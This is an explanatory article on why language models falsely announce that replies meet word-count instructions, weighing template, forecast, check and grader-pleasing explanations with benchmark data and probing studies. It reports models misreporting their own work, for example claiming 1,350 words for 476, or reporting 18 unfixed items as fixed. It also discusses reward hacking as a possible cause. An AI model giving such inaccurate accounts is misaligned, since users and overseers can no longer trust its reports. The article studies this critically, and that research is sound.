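# When a language model says "here are exactly 100 words": learned phrase or report of a check?

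## What is a compliance announcement, and what could produce one?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. A compliance announcement is a statement in the reply that the reply meets an instruction, such as "here are exactly 100 words", "word count: 100" or "this meets all your requirements". Many requests set a condition that anyone can test afterwards, such as a length or a number of items, and many replies include an announcement about that condition. The announcement can come before, within or after the text it describes, and it is often false. Models may have learned the phrase from examples or because graders scored it well in training, or the phrase may report something the model checked.

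Language Log's *An editorial dialog with GPT-4*, a post on a linguistics blog from spring 2024, shows the problem plainly. A writer had an essay of 4,869 words, and the publication preferred 1,350 to 2,700. The blogger asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, then running on the GPT-4 model, to shorten it. These are the turns in which ChatGPT commented on the length of the whole text:

| Request | Announcement | Actual words |
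|---|---|---|
| 2,700 words or fewer | "approximately 1100 words" | 1,056 |
| between 1,350 and 2,700 | "approximately 800 words" | 647 |
| at least 1,350 | "should now meet your requirement of at least 1350 words" | 740 |
| expand to 1,350 | "should be closer to your target word count" | 705 |
| exactly 1,350 | "carefully edited to meet the exact word count of 1350 words" | 476 |
| try again, longer | "aiming to meet the exact word count of 1350 words" | 581 |

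The first estimate was 4% too high and the second 24%. When the user asked for exactly 1,350 words, the announced figure was nearly three times the real one. So ChatGPT's numbers were more accurate when it had not been given an exact target. ChatGPT announced "approximately 800" words in a reply that had opened with a promise to stay within the target range. Since 800 lies outside that range, the number can't be an echo of the request. The later announcements do echo the requests, down to the wording. ChatGPT answered "at least" with "at least" and "exactly" with "exact".

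This is one conversation with an old system, and the requests came in only one order, so it proves little about cause. Mark Liberman, a linguist who writes for the blog, said in the comments that he was surprised by the system's confident promise of a word count and its confident claim to have delivered it, not by the bad counting. He noted that it could have said that it can't edit to a specific length.

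Ordinary users reported the same problem on OpenAI's forum. In a bug report titled *ChatGPT-4 Failing to deliver requested word counts*, RidleyRH described requesting a 6,000-word chapter in three parts of 2,000 words each. The parts came out short, but ChatGPT "verified" that they were the right length. In an older thread, *ChatGPT cannot count words or produce word-count-limited text*, a user asked for a 500-word essay on *Twelfth Night* with a word count at the end. The last line read "This essay has 538 words", which matched neither the request nor LibreOffice's count of 355.

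Newer models still miss requested word counts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (with its reasoning switched off), for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models hit the target 49.5% of the time under the plainest wording. False announcements also persist, at least in small models. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) examined 233 Chinese answers from two Qwen models and found that 29 included an unprompted claim about their length, of which 16 were false. None of the answers included a statement that it had fallen short.

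### What counts as a word

Whether an announcement is false depends on how words are counted, and studies count them differently. Zhan and colleagues split the entire visible output at its spaces, so headings and any sentences framing the answer count, and "well-known" is one word. Yuan leaves out punctuation and counts each Chinese character, and each unbroken run of Latin letters or digits, as one word. Read literally, this rule makes "well-known" two words.

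If a reply opens with "Here are exactly 100 words:" and then gives a hundred words, it has 105 under the whole-output rule, so the announcement is false because its own five words count. It would be true if the text after it had 95 words. Yuan instead measures an "effective body", which is the answer without the model's pleasantries to the user or sentences it has duplicated. Of 72 prompts with a length requirement, one repair method met the length on 62 when everything counted and on 55 when only the effective body did.

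A third approach comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which made this kind of testing standard. The researchers collected 25 types of instruction that ordinary code can check, for example by counting the words in a reply. They scored each reply twice. For the strict score, the code checks the reply as it stands. For the loose score, a reply also passes if it follows the instruction after the code strips the formatting asterisks, the first line or the last line, so an opener like "Sure, here it is:" doesn't make the reply fail. They warn that the loose score can wrongly pass a reply that broke its word limit but meets it once the first line is gone.

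Counting conventions can't account for the 476-word text, because they change a count by only a few words, or by a few per cent in a longer piece. They do matter when the announced count is 100 and a checker finds 103, so anyone who scores announcements has to fix the counting rule first or allow a margin, as Yuan did with 10% either way for stated counts.

### Tokens, and why position matters

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says 100 tokens is roughly 75 English words and warns that a token count is not a word count. To write, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. This loop contains no word counter, but that doesn't settle whether something inside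 the network keeps count.

Tokens make counting words harder, but they don't explain why ChatGPT's wrong answer so often equals the number in the request. A forum member who answered RidleyRH blamed the whole problem on ChatGPT counting tokens instead of words. At OpenAI's rate, though, 476 words are about 635 tokens, far below 1,350. The 647-word text is about 860 tokens, which fits "approximately 800" fairly well, but the 1,056-word text is about 1,400 tokens, and ChatGPT put it at 1,100.

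Because the model writes from left to right, the position of an announcement limits what it could possibly report.

When a model writes "here are exactly 100 words" before drafting the text, the preface can be a promise or a forecast but not a finding, because there are no words to count yet. The preface can report a real result if the model already has a draft and then copies it without changes. Reasoning models produce tokens that the user doesn't see before the visible answer, and those can hold a full draft and a count of it. A draft can also come from an earlier turn of the conversation.

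A model can keep a running tally inside the text. Someone in the *Twelfth Night* thread suggested having ChatGPT number each word as it goes, as in "How 1 now 2 brown 3 cow 4". The model then only has to add one to the previous number instead of counting a whole page, and the last number does depend on the text. However, the answer is unpleasant to read until the numbers are removed.

A closing count, such as "This essay has 538 words", comes when the whole text is available to the model, so it could be a report of a check, but it doesn't have to be. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that when models were asked to append the actual count, the counts they stated were closer to the requested length than the real lengths were.

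The vaguest kind of announcement is a general assurance that the answer meets the requirements. One answer that Yuan examined includes the claim that it "totals more than the required 501 characters and fully meets your needs", but it has only 438 characters. The second half of that claim is vaguer than the first because it covers every requirement without naming any. In another of Yuan's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model received a list of what was wrong with its answer, with target values, and instructions to fix only those items and report on each. It reported 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them were not. In 13 of 27 replies, it sent the report without an answer.

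### How training and grading could shape the phrase

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. At that stage it continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office, and stops.

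Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on sample replies, adjusting it to make each token of those replies more likely. If the samples include "Here is a 100-word summary:", the model learns to write that phrase in the same way it learns the rest of the text. A person who wrote a sample may have counted the words first, but the model is trained only on the finished text, which doesn't include the counting.

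In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert writes that fine-tuning works on each token, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the response as a whole and shows the model what a better response looks like without prescribing one. A phrase can therefore spread even if nobody put it in any sample, as long as replies that contain it tend to score well.

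Much then depends on the grader. A programmatic checker counts the words and ignores what the reply claims about itself. Other graders are more easily influenced by such claims. One is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Another is a judge, a language model that reads the reply and grades it, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert prints a rubric for a request for five obscure museum artifacts, and its first item is that the response "includes exactly five distinct artifacts as requested". Five artifacts are easy to count by reading. If the requirement were "exactly 350 words", the judge would have the same difficulty counting as the model it is grading, and the reply's announcement would give it an answer. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2023 that grading by model is only as good as the model doing it.

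Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding replies among its known results, along with stock phrases like "Certainly!", which opens three of ChatGPT's replies in the Language Log conversation. He also calls it an open question which errors in training cause which of these habits. These general findings make it plausible that graders taught models to announce compliance, but that claim needs its own evidence.

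### Four explanations

The simplest account is that the announcement is a template, which the model produces because the request calls for it, whether or not it is true of the reply. A request for exactly 1,350 words makes "the exact word count of 1350 words" likely somewhere in the answer, just as "Dear Sir" at the top of a letter makes "Yours faithfully" likely at the bottom. If this account is complete, the model will announce the requested number as often when the reply misses the target as when it meets it.

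The announcement could also be a forecast. The model's internal state may carry an estimate of how long the text will run, and the sentence may express that estimate. If the text misses the requested length, the announced figure should then match the planned length. That will usually be near the request, which makes forecasts hard to tell from templates. But a forecast should change when the task changes the plan, for instance when the topic is too thin to fill 1,350 words, and a template should not. If a text breaks off early, a forecast should still give the planned length rather than the actual one.

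The announcement could instead report a check, meaning any process, inside the model or in a tool, whose result depends on the actual text and could have come out differently. A procedure that returns 1,350 for every text is therefore not a check. The clearest example of a check is running code. In the thread that RidleyRH started, the member who replied had ChatGPT count the words of a text unaided, and it got the number wrong. It got the right number when the member had it run a few lines of Python. If the announcement reports a check and the text misses the requested length, the reply should give the true count or admit the miss, unless the model rewrites the text before the user sees it. A poor check will also make errors, but its counts should scatter around the real length, not the requested one.

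The remaining possibility is that the model learned to make the announcement because replies that included it pleased graders and so scored better in training. If so, the announcement should still appear when the word count is wrong, as a template would, and may even become more emphatic. It should become more common over the course of reinforcement learning, especially with graders that can't count, and less common where code sets the score, since the announcement earns no credit there. This account leaves open whether anything in the model detects the error at the time, which bears on whether the claim is insincere.

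This last explanation looks just like a template in a single transcript, and both can be true, since fine-tuning may supply the phrase and reinforcement learning may then make it habitual. Only the training history can separate them, for instance through a comparison of the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or trained with two different graders. A forecast and a check are easier to distinguish, because an experimenter can change the text after the plan is fixed and see whether the closing count changes with it.

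The old cases already raise some difficulties for all four explanations. A working check would not count 476 words as 1,350, so a check can't explain that turn, while a template or a claim meant to please a grader fits it well. But a template that copies its number from the request would not produce "approximately 800" when the user wanted at least 1,350, or 538 for an essay of 500. Those two numbers look more like estimates, either of the text the model wrote or of a text it was heading towards and never wrote.

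## Does the announced count follow the text or the request?

When a reply has exactly the requested number of words, a correct announcement could have come from either the request or the text. Only when a reply misses the target can we tell which one the announcement follows. So it helps to know how often models miss and by how much.

### How often exact counts come out right

Zhan and colleagues measured the 49.5% success rate for answers of 5 to 12 words on 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, 25 at each of four target lengths. Each model answered every task three times under each wording of the instruction. They ran thirteen models but left two Gemini models out of the main results. The saved answers from those two averaged roughly three words whatever the target, and a fault in how the software extracted them may partly explain this.

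Most misses were small. Under the plain wording, answers were off by 0.71 words on average, counting perfect answers as zero. When the researchers accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, the six models in that comparison complied 89.4% of the time. The models differed a lot in how often they hit the exact target: 82.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 62.7% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for Mistral Small.

The point of the study was to change the wording while the requirement stayed the same:

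| Instruction | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" (the plain wording) | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

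The last row comes from a second run, in which the plain wording scored 49.2%.

Negatives alone don't explain the low scores. The double negative in the top row did no harm, while an affirmative sentence with the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", scored only 36.7% across nine models, compared with 54.9% for the plain wording on the same models. The effect also varied by model. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.7% to 4.7% but barely changed that of Claude Opus 4.8, which dropped to 24.0% under "Use no word count except N". Five human annotators judged six of the study's wordings, including the plain one and the two worst in the table. For each wording, at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words.

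This shows that an announcement's truth rate means little by itself. Suppose a model announced exact compliance in every answer (leaving aside the words that the announcement adds). The announcement would be true about half the time under the plain wording and less than a fifth of the time under the worst one, even though the model made the claim in the same way each time. A template announcement is true exactly as often as the reply complies. If the model had checked, its announcements should be true more often than that, because it could change the number or drop the claim when the reply missed the target.

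The 49.5% figure comes from models with almost no room to work things out. Zhan and colleagues switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped each output at 120 tokens, about 90 words at OpenAI's rate. That is enough for a 12-word answer but not for several drafts and a count of each. With room to reason, a model can do much better at short lengths. In the main *LIFEBench* test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini missed a 16-word target by 1% on average. A one-word miss is about 6% of 16, so at least three in four replies must have been exact.

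Longer targets are another matter. The *LIFEBench* researchers assembled 360 tasks in English and Chinese, most of them from existing datasets, and asked for each at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters). They phrased each length as "equal to", "at most" and "at least", which makes 10,800 prompts for each of 26 models. To score a reply, they first computed its deviation:

d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

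For "equal to", the score is 100e^(5d) if the reply is too short and 100e^(−2d) otherwise, so a short reply loses more points than one that is too long by the same proportion. A reply that is 10% short scores 61, and one that is 10% over scores 82. A reply at half the requested length scores 8.

On "equal to" instructions, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60. At 8,192 words, the best score was 39.4, from Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-4o fell short of that target by 86% on average, writing about 1,150 words. The looser instructions were much easier, and 19 models averaged above 90 on "at most". "This is under 500 words" is therefore far more likely to be true than "this is exactly 500 words", whether the sentence is a learned phrase or the report of a check.

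### What models state when asked for a count

When a model is asked for 8,192 words and writes 1,150, it should be easy to tell which number its stated count is closer to. *LIFEBench* collected such counts in a separate experiment. It used 60 of its tasks and seven target lengths, from 128 to 8,192 words, and added an instruction to end the reply with the number of words actually generated, "rather than the instructed target", in a fixed format. It then compared each stated count with the real one.

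Most models wrote too much at the shorter targets and too little at the longer ones. The counts they stated missed the targets in the same directions, but by less. The stated counts therefore tended to err towards the request, understating the length of texts that were too long and overstating the length of texts that were too short.

GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, stated counts that matched the instructions even when its texts did not. The researchers read this as a sign that it assumes compliance and doesn't measure anything. Its counts followed the request, as expected of a learned phrase, even though the prompt told it not to give the target. For most models, though, the stated number differed from the request in the same direction as the text did, so something besides the request influenced it.

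Some models did better. The researchers single out o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet (with and without its reasoning mode) for more accurate counts. They also note that Gemini-2.5-Pro and o1-mini consistently stated too few words. The table sets these findings beside the models' scores for "equal to" in the main test:

| Model | Score at 128 words | At 1,024 | At 8,192 | Average over ten lengths | Counts stated for its own text |
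|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 81.8 | 77.8 | 16.7 | 75.4 | more accurate than most |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet-Thinking | 77.4 | 58.1 | 36.1 | 61.3 | more accurate than most |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.8 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 60.0 | more accurate than most, but too low |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 74.3 | 53.6 | 25.9 | 55.4 | more accurate than most |
| o1-mini | 66.6 | 40.3 | 3.1 | 48.3 | too low |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 35.6 | 58.4 | 1.6 | 35.2 | same as the request |

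The models that stated their lengths more accurately also followed length instructions best. The researchers suggest that awareness of length helps a model comply. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the models had no such awareness and always stated the requested number. Suppose one such model misses its targets by 5% and another by 50%. Their stated counts will be wrong by about the same percentages, so the model that follows instructions better will look more self-aware, although neither has checked its text.

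In a second experiment, the prompt told models to insert a marker after every 100 words, with target lengths from 512 to 8,192 words, so each marker amounts to a claim that the model has written another 100 words. Most models kept the gaps close to 100 words at short and medium targets, and o3-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet-Thinking kept them precise at every length. The gaps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's texts ranged from 50 to 800 words. Since most models also stated totals that leaned towards the requested length, it seems that some can keep a rough tally while writing and still state a total that doesn't reflect it.

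The models gave all these counts because the prompt asked for them, so the experiment doesn't show how often models volunteer a count, and volunteered counts might differ. They could follow the request even more closely, because ordinary users don't warn a model against repeating the target. On the other hand, the prompt required a count from models that might otherwise have omitted it. The models are also old by now, the newest dating from spring 2025.

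### Weighing the text against the request

"Leans towards the request" can be made into a number. Treat the stated count as a weighted sum of the actual length and the requested length:

stated = w × actual + (1 − w) × requested

Here w is the weight on the actual text. A perfect report has w = 1 and a pure template has w = 0. Rearranging gives the weight for a single reply:

w = (stated − requested) / (actual − requested)

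Here are some invented replies to a request for exactly 200 words:

| Actual words | Stated count | w |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | 1 |
| 150 | 185 | 0.3 |
| 150 | 130 | 1.4 |
| 199 | 200 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | undefined |

If a model is asked for 200 words, writes 150 and claims 200, the number comes from the request. If it claims 185, the text had some influence but the request had more. If it claims 130, the number looks like a poor estimate of the text. Copying the request can't explain that claim, because 130 is further from 200 than the true count is.

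The last row shows why replies that hit the target can't be used to estimate w. The formula divides zero by zero, and every value of w predicts the same announcement. Near misses are almost as uninformative. The 199-word reply gives w = 0, but a model that counted and slipped by one word would also have stated 200. Under the plain wording, Zhan and colleagues found that half of the answers missed the target, with an average error of 0.71 words. Most of those misses were probably near misses, so these answers would be poorly suited to this test.

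The formula also applies to the old anecdotes. The 476-word text that ChatGPT announced as 1,350 words gives w = 0. The *Twelfth Night* essay, with 500 words requested, 355 written and 538 stated, gives about −0.26. The stated count is above the request while the actual count is below it, so it doesn't fit a copy of the request, an accurate count, or any mixture of the two.

One reply proves little, so in practice a researcher would collect many and fit the weights by regression. There is a trap here. Models write more when a user asks for more, so actual and requested length rise together, and a stated count can appear to follow the text when it only follows the model's usual habits. Suppose a model's replies to 1,000-word requests usually come to about 800 words, and this time it has written one of 700 and one of 900:

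| Where the number comes from | Stated for the 700-word reply | Stated for the 900-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The model's usual length for such requests | 800 | 800 |
| The text itself | 700 | 900 |

The model would have stated 800 whatever it had written, yet the 700-word reply, taken alone, gives w = 0.67, which looks like a fairly good report. Comparing several replies to the same request shows whether the stated count rises and falls with the text.

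A model could still give a correct closing count without checking the text, by planning 700 words, writing 700 and then stating the plan. To rule this out, the experimenter has to cut or add a paragraph before the model gives its count.

The rewordings that Zhan and colleagues tested would be useful for distinguishing the two, because they change how far answers fall from the target length without changing the number in the request. With the wording "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the average error rose from 0.71 words to 2.96. An experimenter could also ask the model to state its word count, and leave that statement out of the total. The stated counts should spread out along with the actual lengths if they come from the text, and stay the same if they come from the request.

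The published *LIFEBench* analysis plots real and stated counts against the requested length and fits a separate curve to each. If a model copies the request, its stated count equals the requested length all along the curve. The distance between the two curves shows how strongly the request influences the stated count on average, and for most models it has a real influence. The experiment can't show that the text accounts for the rest, because the curves average over all replies with the same target length. A model that stated its usual length for each target, whatever the length of the particular reply, would produce the same curves.

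A low stated count doesn't always mean the count is independent of the request, either. In the main test, Gemini-2.5-Pro mostly overshot its targets between 1,024 and 4,096 words, and when a text is too long, a pull towards the request makes the stated count too low. But o1-mini's texts fell short by about half at 4,096 words and by about 80% at 8,192, so a pull towards the request should have made its stated counts too high. If they were still too low at those lengths, as "consistently" implies, o1-mini's weight on the actual text was above 1 there, and it wasn't copying the requested number.

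### Announcements that break their own rule

"Here are exactly 100 words:" adds five words to a reply, an error that matters much more in a short answer than in an essay. If a user wants eight words in total, "Here are exactly eight words:" leaves only three for the answer.

However, openers like this explain almost none of the failures Zhan and colleagues found. They searched the second set of answers for openings such as "Here is", "Here's" and "The answer is", and found them in under 0.4% of outputs under every wording. These answers were very short, and the search counted the phrases without checking whether they were true.

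The problem is starker when a rule bans a letter, because the model can't name the letter without using it. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule that code can check, with one to twelve rules in each prompt. One rule banned a letter from the whole response. Of the 5,267 failures on that rule, 4,022 had the letter in the content itself, and 989 were refusals that used it in their explanation. In another 210, the model used the letter when it restated the rule, as in "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'". The remaining 46 came from a quirk in how the code handled capitals.

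The 210 cases are only 4% of the failures, and five models produced nearly all 210. Three Claude models produced 130, Kimi K2.6 produced 46 and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 30. Restatements made up almost a third of Claude 4.7 Opus's failures on this rule. The GPT, Llama, Grok and Qwen models had none.

A model can restate a rule without claiming to have met it, so not every restatement announces compliance. Some restatements may not be part of the answer. Vasileva asked models to put the answer between tags and scored only that part, but when a model left the tags out, as Kimi and DeepSeek often did, the code read the entire response, including any reasoning in it.

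An earlier version of the test, with 30 kinds of rule, gives clearer examples. Vasileva audited its 55,962 failures and found 3,721 in which the text followed the rule but a note about the text then broke it. A model would write an essay without a "j" and add "Note: I wrote this without using the letter 'j' anywhere". Such notes spoiled 375 replies that had otherwise avoided the banned letter. They also broke rules that banned digits or repeated words. For GPT-5.4 Pro, they accounted for 78% of failures to avoid a letter.

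These notes are odd evidence because they are true of the essay but false of the reply. They show that a model can follow a rule for a whole essay and break it as soon as it starts to describe the essay. They don't show that the model failed to check, since a human writer might add the same note and regard it as outside the essay. The scoring code could not make that distinction.

Only eight of the spoiled replies involved an exact word count, but this doesn't show that models rarely comment on their word counts. The audit looked for replies that would have passed without the note, and few replies had the right word count to begin with. Exact word counts are among the rules that models met least often, at 15% or less overall in the final test.

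A careful writer can include the announcement's own words in the count, as in the true sentence "This text contains exactly 6 words". One of Vasileva's rules requires the response to include "This text contains exactly N words", where N is a numeral equal to the number of words in the whole response. Models passed 22% of the time when this was the only rule and 13% overall.

This prompt asks the model to announce a count but doesn't specify one, so the model can't copy the number from the prompt. It has to choose a length and write to it, or write the text and count. The low pass rate suggests that neither works well for most models. But the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a failing model picked a round number and missed it or tried to count and got it wrong.

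### How often are volunteered announcements true?

Neither *LIFEBench* nor the studies by Zhan and colleagues and Vasileva report how often unsolicited announcements are true. The closest figure comes from Yuan, who found that 13 of 29 unprompted claims about length by two small models were true. This result may not hold for larger models.

A bigger sample of the same kind would still leave the main question open, because a truth rate has to be set against the rate at which the replies comply. Take 1,000 invented replies to the same request, half of which meet it:

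| | Announcements in the 500 replies that comply | Announcements in the 500 that miss | Share of announcements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link to the text | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Some link to the text | 200 | 50 | 80% |

In the top row, the model is as likely to announce success after a miss as after a hit, as expected if the announcement is a template. In the bottom row, something makes the model announce success less often when the text is wrong. Telling these apart requires counting replies without an announcement as well as those with one. The method also covers vague assurances such as "this meets all your requirements", which contain no number and so have no w. The replies must again answer the same request, because easy requests may produce both more successes and more announcements, which alone would create a link between the two.

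When a request is impossible to fulfil, any claim of full compliance is false, so there is no need to check the text. Vasileva included 444 such requests, such as a prompt that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". She writes that they produced no "hallucinated compliance", but her evidence is that no response passed every rule. With contradictory rules, that would be true even if every response claimed to comply.

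## Can a model know how many words it writes?

A stated word count can be a report of a check only if something in the system tracked the length of the text. The simplest way to test whether a model can do this unaided is to show it a text and ask how long the text is.

In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) gave eleven models single sentences of one to ten words and asked how many "tokens" each contained, without worked examples or instructions to reason. On average, the models were right at least 95% of the time for sentences of one or two words and less than 20% of the time for sentences of ten. These results may understate the models' ability to count words, because Xie and Lee scored the answers against the number of words, and a model that took "tokens" literally was marked wrong.

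Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, used longer texts. They had three small open models summarise US government reports in 100 to 400 tokens, then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. The models made bigger errors on longer summaries, whether they were counting tokens, words or sentences.

### Signals inside the network

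A network may contain information about length even when the model's answers are poor. As a model processes a token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. Researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some quantity from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain information about that quantity.

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models shorten single sentences and used a probe to predict each output token's position (third, tenth and so on). They measured the probe's accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probe did best on the second layer's attention output (attention is the part of a network that brings in information from earlier tokens). For Llama-2-7B, R²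 there was 0.95 when the prompt set no length and 0.99 when it did.

The researchers also changed the signal in a larger Llama model. They took the individual numbers that best predicted position and multiplied them by various factors as the model wrote. Negative factors made the summaries longer. Positive factors made them shorter, but only with the prompt that gave the most detail about length. Changing the numbers that carried the least information about position had little effect. So the model seems to use this signal to control length, at least in one-sentence summaries.

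Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out in more detail how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line. Models learn from a lot of text with a fixed line width, such as source code and email archives, and to continue it they have to predict where each line breaks. Claude does this in steps:

1. It estimates how many characters it has written since the last line break.
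2. It estimates the line width from the earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to estimate how much room is left.
4. It compares that room with the length of the word it is about to write, and breaks the line if the word won't fit.

In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Claude starts a new line.

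The character count is an estimate. Parts of the network take the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by about four characters per token, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Probes that read the count from the network on lines of up to 150 characters were typically off by five characters, and the count gets less precise as the line gets longer.

When the researchers deleted the count signal, Claude's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the signal with one for a different count, they could change whether Claude broke the line. This is good evidence that the network uses the count to decide when to break lines. The count is in characters and restarts on every line, so it isn't a word count for an essay.

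A model with a good signal for its position in tokens could convert that position into a rough word count, which would be enough to justify saying "approximately 1100 words" but not "exactly 1100 words".

### A length planned before the first word

To write a preface such as "here is a 300-word summary", a model needs information about text it hasn't written yet. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) probed models for this information after they had read a prompt but before they wrote anything. In four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe's predictions correlated strongly with the length of the coming reply. The correlation was weaker in the base versions of those models, which had not been fine-tuned. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately.

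The researchers call this planning, which may be too strong a word. A request for an essay usually gets a longer reply than a request for the name of a capital city, so a probe could predict the length by recognising the type of request, even if the network had not settled on a length. Either way, the network contains information about the reply's likely length, and a model could in principle use it to make a forecast.

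The forecast can also improve as the model writes. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a system called TRAIL, which reads a model's internal numbers at every token and updates a prediction of how much text remains. The prediction is meant to help schedule computing work, and the model does not use it to write its reply.

### From a signal to a sentence

Researchers can use these probes to find length information in the network even if the part that writes "word count: 300" never uses it. Similarly, the inner ear helps us keep our balance, but we can't use it to state the angle of our head in degrees.

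Dong and colleagues tested this gap by asking the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. A probe on the same networks did far better. So for length, at least, these models' statements about themselves were a poor guide to what was going on inside them. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the probe learned from many examples labeled with the right answer and the models had no such practice. The models are also small and old, and newer ones may have better access to their own signals.

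A fairer test would let a model finish a text, alter its internal position signal to indicate a text 20% longer, and then have the model state the count. If the stated number rises by about 20%, the announcement uses the signal; if the model still gives the number in the request, it doesn't. Moon and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues made the first half of this experiment possible, but they measured effects on the length of summaries and the position of line breaks.

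### Drafts counted in the reasoning

Reasoning models can also write a draft and count its words before the user sees anything. *LIFEBench* prints three examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in each of which the model had to expand a short story about a beach trip to an exact length.

When asked for 16 words, Claude wrote a sentence and numbered every word, and the total was right. It then tried to improve the sentence. It first counted 16 words in the new version, but noticed that it had numbered the final full stop, so there were only 15. It swapped one word for another and still counted 15. Then it rewrote part of the sentence, counted 16 and used that version as its reply, which did have 16 words. This was a real check because the result depended on the text, and Claude changed the text both times the count fell short. The reasoning took 466 words.

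When asked for 1,024 words, Claude stopped numbering individual words and instead wrote a total after each sentence. Several totals were wrong. It counted ten words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine, and six in "Sarah and I exchanged glances", which has five. After more than 5,000 words of reasoning, it concluded "Total word count: 1024 words exactly. Perfect!", but the reply had 1,088 words.

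The total in that conclusion more likely came from the request than from a count, even though it follows something that looks like counting. With small errors in dozens of sentences, a count would rarely match the requested number exactly by chance.

When asked for 8,192 words, Claude began with an outline that gave each section a word budget, for a total of 8,200. It then drafted the story and ended the draft with "Word count: approximately 8200 words". Claude probably repeated the outline's total instead of counting the draft. The reply had 8,961 words and differed from the draft, with a character called Maya renamed Ava, so even a perfect count of the draft would not have been a count of the reply.

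The researchers conclude in their main text that this kind of reasoning only partly solves the problem at short lengths and fails at longer ones. But in their appendix they credit the model with precise control even at 8,192 words, which is hard to reconcile with a reply 9% over the target. These three examples come from one model released in early 2025, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also show that a reader can't simply trust a count in the reasoning. Numbering every word is much better evidence of a check than confidently stating a total.

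### Numbers on the page

The 16-word count worked because Claude wrote the numbers down, as a forum user suggested for the *Twelfth Night* essay. Here is a shorter case:

> The 1 old 2 dog 3 slept 4 by 5 the 6 warm 7 stove 8

If a model numbers each word of a sentence as it writes, the last number is the total, and a model that announces "8 words" can copy it from there. If the user had asked for ten words, the last number in the same sentence would still be 8, so an announcement of ten would have to come from something other than the numbering.

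The method fails if the model misnumbers a word. In "the 6 warm 7 iron 7 stove 8", the model has used 7 twice, so the last number is 8 although the sentence has nine words. But anyone can see this mistake, unlike a mistake inside the network.

Xie and Lee turned this idea into a prompt that counts down. The model has to write the target number, then a word, then the next number down, then another word, until it reaches zero and stops. Software removes the numbers afterwards. They tested it on requests for passages of 1 to 1,000 English words:

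| Model | Exact length with a plain request | With the countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

Most of the models improved greatly without extra training. The results for o4-mini were mixed. Its average error rose from 34 words to 347, and it sometimes refused the task or stopped after the first few numbers.

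The countdown can also make the writing worse. On a set of 175 more varied questions, it raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers with exactly the requested length from 9.7% to 74.9% (the paper's abstract gives a figure over 95%, which the detailed results don't support), but the quality score from a judge model fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then revised it with the countdown, 66.9% of its answers were exact and its quality score rose to 5.33.

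Counting down is better for hitting a target, because it shows how many words are left. Counting up is better for reporting the length, because a countdown starts from the requested number and can reach zero even if a word is missing, leaving the text one word short. This happened in 87% of the countdown's failures on *LIFEBench* tasks, because the model had run a number and its word together.

### Training a model to count its own replies

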